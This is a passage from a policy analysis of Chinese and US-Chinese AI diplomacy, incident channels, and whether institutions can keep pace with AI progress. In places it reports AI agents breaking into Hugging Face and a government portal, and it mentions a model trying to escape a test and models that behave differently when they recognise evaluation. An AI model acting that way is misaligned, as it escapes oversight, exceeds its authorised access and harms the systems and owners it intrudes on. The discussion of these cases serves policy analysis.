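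The published record is good evidence that the Chinese state currently prioritises AI adoption. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was a year away, and it would not include a secret programme. A government that doesn't expect AI to give any country a decisive advantage has less to gain from cheating on an agreement, but also less reason to make concessions to get one.

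### The case that the diplomacy serves China's interests

A more sceptical view is that Beijing's proposals are a way to win markets and allies while Chinese companies catch up. Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on them, especially because those countries have few cheap American alternatives. Caixin Global likewise sees WAICO as a sign that China wants to lead on standards and infrastructure.

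The agreement partly supports this reading. Its platform for matching supply and demand would favour the member with the most to supply, and common technical standards would favour whoever drafts them. Moonshot also released Kimi K3, its most powerful model, during the Shanghai conference, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. Costigan doubts the promise to respect every country's culture and choices. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's work on its own language model, which is meant to reduce Taiwan's dependence on Chinese data and models.

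According to Lu, Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to talk about it seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open why Xi's interest in safety came when it did. Officials may have become more worried because there is now more to worry about. They may also have noticed that a country seeking to lead on AI has to sound responsible to foreign customers.

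There is less evidence that China is using diplomacy to gain time. Bessent told CNBC in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. But if delay were Beijing's main aim, its simplest move would be to support every American call for a slowdown, since the follower gains most when the leader slows. Its proposals call for an end to technology barriers, which would help Chinese companies catch up whether or not anyone slowed down, but they do not call for a slowdown.

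The organisation has so far been slow to gain influence. Its 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's 193 states, and none is a leading Western power. Magliveras expects the European Union, which has its own AI law, never to join. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations did not go especially well. She finds this offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she calls it a success.

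### Chinese scientists who back limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. Since October 2023 they have met Western colleagues such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The best-known Chinese participants are Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Both work at Tsinghua University.

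At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities and intentions. The first red line would forbid fully automated AI research, which Amodei's speed limit is also meant to prevent. In Venice that September, they called for research into how states could verify one another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

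Yao and Zhang also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. They have kept official favour despite such views. In June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, Xi wrote to Yao to praise his teaching. The dialogues are still not binding on anyone, and the people who sign their statements do not run China's leading AI companies. But the dialogues are valuable because each government now has respected scientists of its own who can vouch for the danger, which matters if an agreement depends on both sides accepting the same evidence.

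### Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic published a paper suggesting that laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance well before Amodei's September essay, is sceptical throughout. It points out that on 1 June, three days before publishing its proposal, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and that on 9 June it released two new models. It argues that a company that frightens the public with its own data also shows investors how advanced its technology is.

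Its practical objections are more interesting than the one about motives:

- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm.
- Models change every few weeks or months, so several generations would pass while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups develop AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

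The last objection is the weakest, because very few of those groups could afford to train a frontier model, and an agreement on pacing only needs to cover those that can. Covert training and rapid change are familiar problems for verification, and limits on compute only partly solve them.

The September plan addresses part of this criticism. The Fudan analysts complained that Anthropic had offered only a vague willingness to slow down, and Amodei has since let in outside evaluators and limited the company's automated research. But he also wants tighter chip controls and an agreement among democracies first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to slow down with America's friends while holding China back by other means.

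Chinese experts who spoke publicly that month discussed the dangers of AI but not the pace of its development. On 24 September, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted two researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Sun Chenghao listed AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared risks. He wanted each government to name the departments responsible, and both to agree on which incidents they must report to each other. Zhou Bo, a retired army colonel, proposed a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it.

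The Foreign Ministry took a similar position. Guo said on 28 September that dialogue with Washington was an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Reporting incidents would not slow any company down, but it would oblige each government to learn what its own laboratories are doing. China could accept it without conceding that the United States may decide how fast Chinese AI should advance.

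## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI at six main meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of AI incidents and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. They did not agree to limit the capability of any model or the compute used to train one.

### From Woodside to Lima

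Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House wanted the talks to address the risks of advanced systems. China's foreign ministry listed an AI dialogue among many areas of cooperation. The two leaders also restored high-level military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

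American and Chinese officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another session, and no second session took place before Biden left office.

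Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision to launch. A president making that decision relies on satellites and radar for warning, and on staff who interpret the signals and suggest a response. Software could do all of that work under the statement, as long as a person gave the order. The three Western powers had gone further by promising human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision. Neither Washington nor Beijing gave up much in Lima, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement was still their first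 joint commitment on military AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The main results concerned trade, including a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to handle disputes. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, an analysis by Zongyuan Zoe Liu for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two governments' accounts. In Liu's description, neither account included an agreement on AI, and she thinks the Board of Trade was designed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

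The summit mattered for the later AI talks mostly because of the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that the two countries should build such a relationship, based on fairness and reciprocity. China used nearly the same words, but its foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave them a wider meaning. He said stability required each side to keep competition within "proper limits" and respect the other's core interests. According to Liu, Washington wanted managed trade, while Beijing wanted managed competition.

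China could call a new round of chip controls a breach of strategic stability under Wang's definition, even if the American officials who imposed them saw no conflict with anything Trump had agreed to. The difference persisted in September, when China's formula was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and American officials titled their fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

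Opinions differed on whether the May summit had achieved anything on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited it with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments, was more guarded, describing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning official AI talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the plans to American fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

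### Two names for one dialogue

The talks began in New York on 20 September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the delegations in Geneva two years earlier. Trade negotiators can more easily bargain over AI and tariffs together, but they are less likely to know how a dangerous model behaves.

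Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
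| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

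Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue could be about chatbots or drones. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Chinese officials continued to write "AI".

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. These would presumably cover an attack on a power grid, but it is less clear whether they would cover a model that a company caught trying to escape from a test. A warning about the model could be more useful.

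Both governments also set limits on the dialogue's purpose. Washington doesn't want any global rules, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing wants other countries to help write global rules. It still wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

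Xi said the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Wang Yi listed this among the points they had agreed on, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump, by contrast, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military AI system malfunctions, the memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because officers would probably be the first to notice.

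### What a hotline can and cannot do

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, known as the "red telephone" although it was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders had sometimes taken half a day to arrive, and in June 1963 the governments agreed to install a direct line. They chose text over speech to avoid hasty words and bad translation.

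The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the planes were doing, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war. His quick, accurate message helped prevent a clash that neither leader wanted.

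In December 1979 President Carter used the same hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Soviet troops stayed for nine years. A hotline can correct a mistake about what the other side is doing, but it does not help when the other side is acting deliberately.

Calls also depend on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. American officials tend to see such calls as a way to prevent accidents, while Chinese officials have often treated them as a favour to withhold when relations are bad.

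AI also makes it harder for a government to prove that an incident was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents running on an American company's servers break into a Chinese power grid. Before hearing from Washington, Beijing sees a 30% chance of a deliberate attack and a 70% chance of an accident. It believes Washington would call after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of attacks, to pass them off as accidents.

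| What Beijing receives | Its new estimate that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|
| A call with an explanation only | 22% |
| A call with technical records that Washington could fake after only 10% of attacks | 5% |
| No call | 63% |

An explanation alone changes little, because an attacker would offer the same one. Records of what the agents did are much more persuasive, though a company may not want to give them to a foreign government. The channel itself also creates a danger, shown in the last row, because once Beijing expects a call, not receiving one looks like a sign of guilt.

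A government's silence about an incident may often be innocent, because it does not always know what its companies' AI has done. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI traced the break-in days later than Hugging Face did. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal. If that portal had been Chinese, American officials could not have explained the breach over the channel until OpenAI had found it and told them. The channel will therefore work no better than each country's rules on what companies must report, and by December Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports.

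The Cold War also offers a model for defining which events call for using the AI channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The two states therefore had a list of events for which they were required to use the hotline. The United States and China have not yet agreed on such a list for the AI channel, or on a duty to use it.

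### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next meeting would add an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. An American rule against renting such chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

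According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Xinhua mentioned no agreement on military AI.

Bessent gave a very different account on CNBC the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he counts such an agreement among the trip's major achievements. He put it in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

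- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The other two would allow the drone to choose, as long as a person had approved the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who approves a hundred machine-generated targets in an hour is involved in every strike but may not have time to judge any of the targets.

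Bessent may have been right despite the Chinese silence. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include weapons, and leaders often agree in conversation to things that neither wants to write down. But when only one side reports a promise, that side has little to appeal to later. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

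Trump also rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI at the APEC meeting. He acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry reported that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no mechanism. Both positions are consistent, since two presidents can strike a bargain without a global regulator. But his rejection of global regulation makes it hard to see how the two countries could later bring in others, as most proposals for a slowdown require.

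On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and made no arms control commitments. China has long avoided formal nuclear negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A country that is behind in compute might use the same argument against a limit on AI.

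### The November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one by 6 December. Officials may have met quietly, or may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the dialogue. There was also no sign that the incident channel had begun operating.

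Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They already have trade matters to discuss, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the fate of a tariff truce that they extended by two months in September. They have announced nothing on AI, and the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern it. The meeting would still be a good time to name a date for the dialogue or for Xi to confirm Bessent's account.

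### What is binding and what can be checked

None of these results is a treaty, and neither country can enforce any of them. The table applies the five questions about an arms control agreement to the four results that directly concern AI.

| | Nuclear statement (2024) | Dialogue (2026) | Incident channel (2026) | Military decisions (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | AI's part in the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing | AI's part in major operations, on Bessent's account |
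| Who takes part | Both governments | Both governments | Both governments | Both, but only Washington has reported it |
| How the parties check | No method | Each knows whether the other attends | Operators can test the line, but not the truth of a message | No method |
| What follows a breach | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| How long it lasts | No term | No term, and one further exchange promised | No term | No term |

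Nobody can verify compliance with the only two results that restrict anything. An inspector could count every missile in China and still not know whether a person or a program makes the final decision to fire them. The United States would have to rely on China's own interest in leaving that decision to a person. That interest is probably strong, because no leader gains from a weapon that might start a war by itself. The incentive is weaker for conventional weapons, because a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

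### First step or substitute

Supporters of the talks think small agreements make larger ones possible. At a Brookings Institution event on 6 October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Chan thinks even an official dialogue with little substance has value, because it shows Chinese officials that their leaders allow discussion of the subject.

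Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw room for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Engineers from both countries could compare ways to evaluate the risk of losing control, test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and build sandboxes that really contain them. None of this requires either side to slow down. Commenting on the September summit in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

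The history of the nuclear hotline gives this view some support. Less than two months after agreeing to it, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1972 they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. But the Soviet stockpile more than tripled in those nine years. If limits on AI took as long to follow the 2026 agreements, they would come in 2035, long after many researchers expect AI to have automated its own development.

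James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more doubtful. Asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would aim for standards, principles and guidelines. By Schelling and Halperin's broad definition, an incident channel already counts as arms control if it makes war less likely, but Lewis is objecting to negotiated limits. Sheehan's technical exchanges could gradually change both of the conditions he cites.

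The more serious worry is that the talks could replace limits. Liu wrote that the new boards from the May summit were "a management device" and not a strategic settlement, and she warned that stability might conceal the rivalry instead of restraining it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said of the three-power nuclear declaration, "We need much more than rhetoric." The same criticism applies to the AI agreements, because a president who faces calls for a slowdown can point to a dialogue with China and carry on as before. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

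So far the record fits this second reading better, since no published result requires any company in either country to change what it does. But only ten weeks have passed since the September summit, and the nuclear hotline looked just as slight in the summer of 1963. The supporters' case would be much stronger if the two governments defined an incident and set a deadline for reporting one, or if Beijing put the promise about military decisions in writing. Neither step would require inspectors or weaken either side's position in the race.

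## Whether institutions can keep pace with the technology

Three years of talks between Washington and Beijing produced no limit on any model, and AI improved greatly in the meantime. Many people see this as part of a wider problem, which is that governments take years to agree on rules and the technology has changed by the time the rules apply. Others think AI changes the world much more slowly than it improves on tests, which would leave governments more time.

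### From Collingridge to Amodei

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why governments struggle to control new technologies. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve this dilemma.

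Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, applied a similar worry to AI and synthetic biology in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He argues that useful technologies have nearly always spread, whatever rulers wanted, and that these two will be especially hard to contain because they improve very fast, have countless uses, can increasingly act without people and let small groups do great damage. He fears catastrophe if containment fails, but also that governments will resort to total surveillance to prevent it. His ten steps towards a narrow path between catastrophe and surveillance include using choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time.

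In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He uses Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked mainly for transparency laws. He argues that legislators in 2023 and 2024 could easily have imposed pointless tests and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic's own safety policy has had this problem, with requirements that matter very little sometimes taking 95% of the compliance effort.

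By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules. He proposed that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of any model that failed. He worried that the steps governments had begun to take were already at least a year behind the technology.

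### Three agreements, counted in doublings

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the long run and every 131 days since 2023.

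A second measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a first step towards shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

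The table compares these rates with how long three sets of rules took to go from first proposal to entry into force. The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) starts when Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the idea at the United Nations. For the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it starts when the Nordic countries proposed international limits on the chemicals that damage it. For the European Union's AI Act, it starts with the European Commission's draft.

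| Agreement | From proposal to entry into force | Months | Doublings at the long-run rate | Doublings at the rate since 2023 | Months for the same fall in loss at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | October 1958 to March 1970 | 137 | 21 | 32 | 19 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 to January 1989 | 69 | 11 | 16 | 10 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Loss has no natural doubling, so the last column shows how long it would now take to fall as much as it would have fallen over the whole interval at the old rate. For the AI Act, which took 39 months, that time is six months at the 2026 rate.

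Nine doublings would turn a five-minute task into one of more than 40 hours. The higher counts are useful only as a measure of speed, because the trend can't sensibly be extended to 32 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into one of four billion hours. The count also depends on the starting date. The NPT took 55 months from the first American draft treaty in August 1965, or about 13 doublings at the recent rate.

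The EU's AI Act fell behind the technology before it was passed. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models during the negotiations. Most of the law's duties were to begin in stages after it took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026, by up to 16 months.

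### Disputes over the yardsticks

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

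Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings is therefore only a rough measure of how much more a model can do.

The sudden drop in loss is the most disputed evidence. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of much delayed research at once. On this reading, the steep line shows one company catching up and may soon flatten. METR has also noticed that two broader indexes of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's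 researchers hypothesized on 5 December that the discrepancy might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

These doubts weaken the case for a sevenfold acceleration, but not the case that AI improves much faster than governments legislate. Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January guess that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated the leading model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the model released ten weeks before it, and she thought her forecast was much too low.

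Some of the best evidence about the current pace is secret. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A legislator could not check the estimate from the published version.

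### What the summits and the United Nations produced

Since 2023 governments have created two sets of international meetings on AI. One is a series of summits that began in Britain, and the other is run by the UN.

| Meeting or body | Time taken | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | 5 months from Britain's announcement | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; an international scientific report |
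| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 6 months after Bletchley | Voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 9 months after Seoul | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | 12 months after Paris | Non-binding declaration, largely about access and development |
| UN scientific panel | 21 months from the decision in principle to the first annual report | An assessment of the evidence, without power to prescribe policy |
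| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 21 months from the decision in principle to the first meeting | A summary by the two chairs |

The summits produced results quickly at first. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) at the time of the Bletchley meeting, and within eight months the institute was testing an Anthropic model before release. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in interim form six months after the meeting and in full after 15. In late 2025 it added shorter updates because a yearly report went out of date too soon.

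The UN moved more slowly but included far more countries. In September 2024, its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records this for the dialogue. The panel has 40 members, and the United States voted against their appointment. The panel presented its first annual report on the opening morning of the dialogue in Geneva, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

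At METR's recent rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled five times in the 21 months between the Compact and the dialogue, a 32-fold increase. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The main themes were human rights, the protection of children, and gaps in access to AI, skills and infrastructure. The summary was not binding. António Guterres told the meeting that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The next session is in New York in May 2027, by which time task length would have doubled more than twice again at the same rate.

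Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, value the dialogue as a rare place for many different countries to meet while other forums are shrinking. That is a reasonable defence of a meeting meant for discussion. The dialogue also helps governments that have no frontier companies and had little influence at Bletchley. But neither the dialogue nor the panel was meant to restrain a frontier developer.

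Slowness is only part of the problem. The first two summits, at Bletchley and Seoul, came closest to addressing frontier safety, and later hosts chose broader subjects. Governments can also move fast when they want the same thing. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they wrote a convention requiring states to report such accidents and brought it into force in six months, less than one and a half doublings. The duty was modest and a disaster had just shown why it was needed, so this case also supports Collingridge's argument.

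### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Delay is more serious if governments could lose the option to act later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how that could happen. It assumes that governments would restrain AI roughly as proposed in the MIRI treaty, which Peter Barnett helped draft.

He mainly argues that it is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run the finished model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Its owner could not prove that every copy was gone, because the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

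Barnett describes 15 ways to lose control of the situation and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Most of the five involve dangerous models that a company has already trained or released. Another is better algorithms, which nobody can unlearn. The spread of chips to unknown owners would be difficult to reverse but not hopeless. He thinks governments could still remove some political obstacles, such as a rival's refusal to accept inspections.

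Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. To do the same training on 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, developers would need a 6,250-fold algorithmic improvement. That would take about eight years at the slowest estimated rate and just over two at the fastest. The NPT took more than eight years to enter into force, and the AI Act took more than two.

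Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first to be dangerous. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before they have decided whether to restrain AI at all. He recommends that they:

- find existing stockpiles of chips, fit new chips with location trackers that owners cannot switch off, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead;
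- keep the manufacture of advanced chips in a few places;
- develop monitoring devices that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a state;
- make AI companies report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stockpiles, and protect whistleblowers;
- start exchanging information with rivals about data centres and the progress of AI.

This follows Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct, and most of the steps would also help a government that wanted only to slow AI or regulate it lightly. Barnett says the burden today would be relatively small. It would fall unevenly, however, because keeping chip-making in a few places means denying it to everyone else. China opposes this as a technology blockade and is spending heavily to overcome it.

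Like the MIRI treaty, Barnett's plan assumes that existing models could not help much in building a more dangerous successor. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, so that assumption is less plausible than it was in August.

### The case that slow adoption leaves time

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known opposing argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. A laboratory may improve its models every few months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and change its routines. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first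 had to redesign their buildings and way of working.

On this view, AI gains power over the world only as fast as people give it important work, and regulators can watch it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may build advanced AI, because they think these would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. They prefer resilience, through steps such as better computer security that limit the damage no matter what AI turns out to do. If they are right, METR's chart of doublings measures the wrong thing, and taking 39 months to write a law is not dangerously slow.

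Some evidence from 2026 supports them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes there. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update, which added more open-ended tasks, also found models weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

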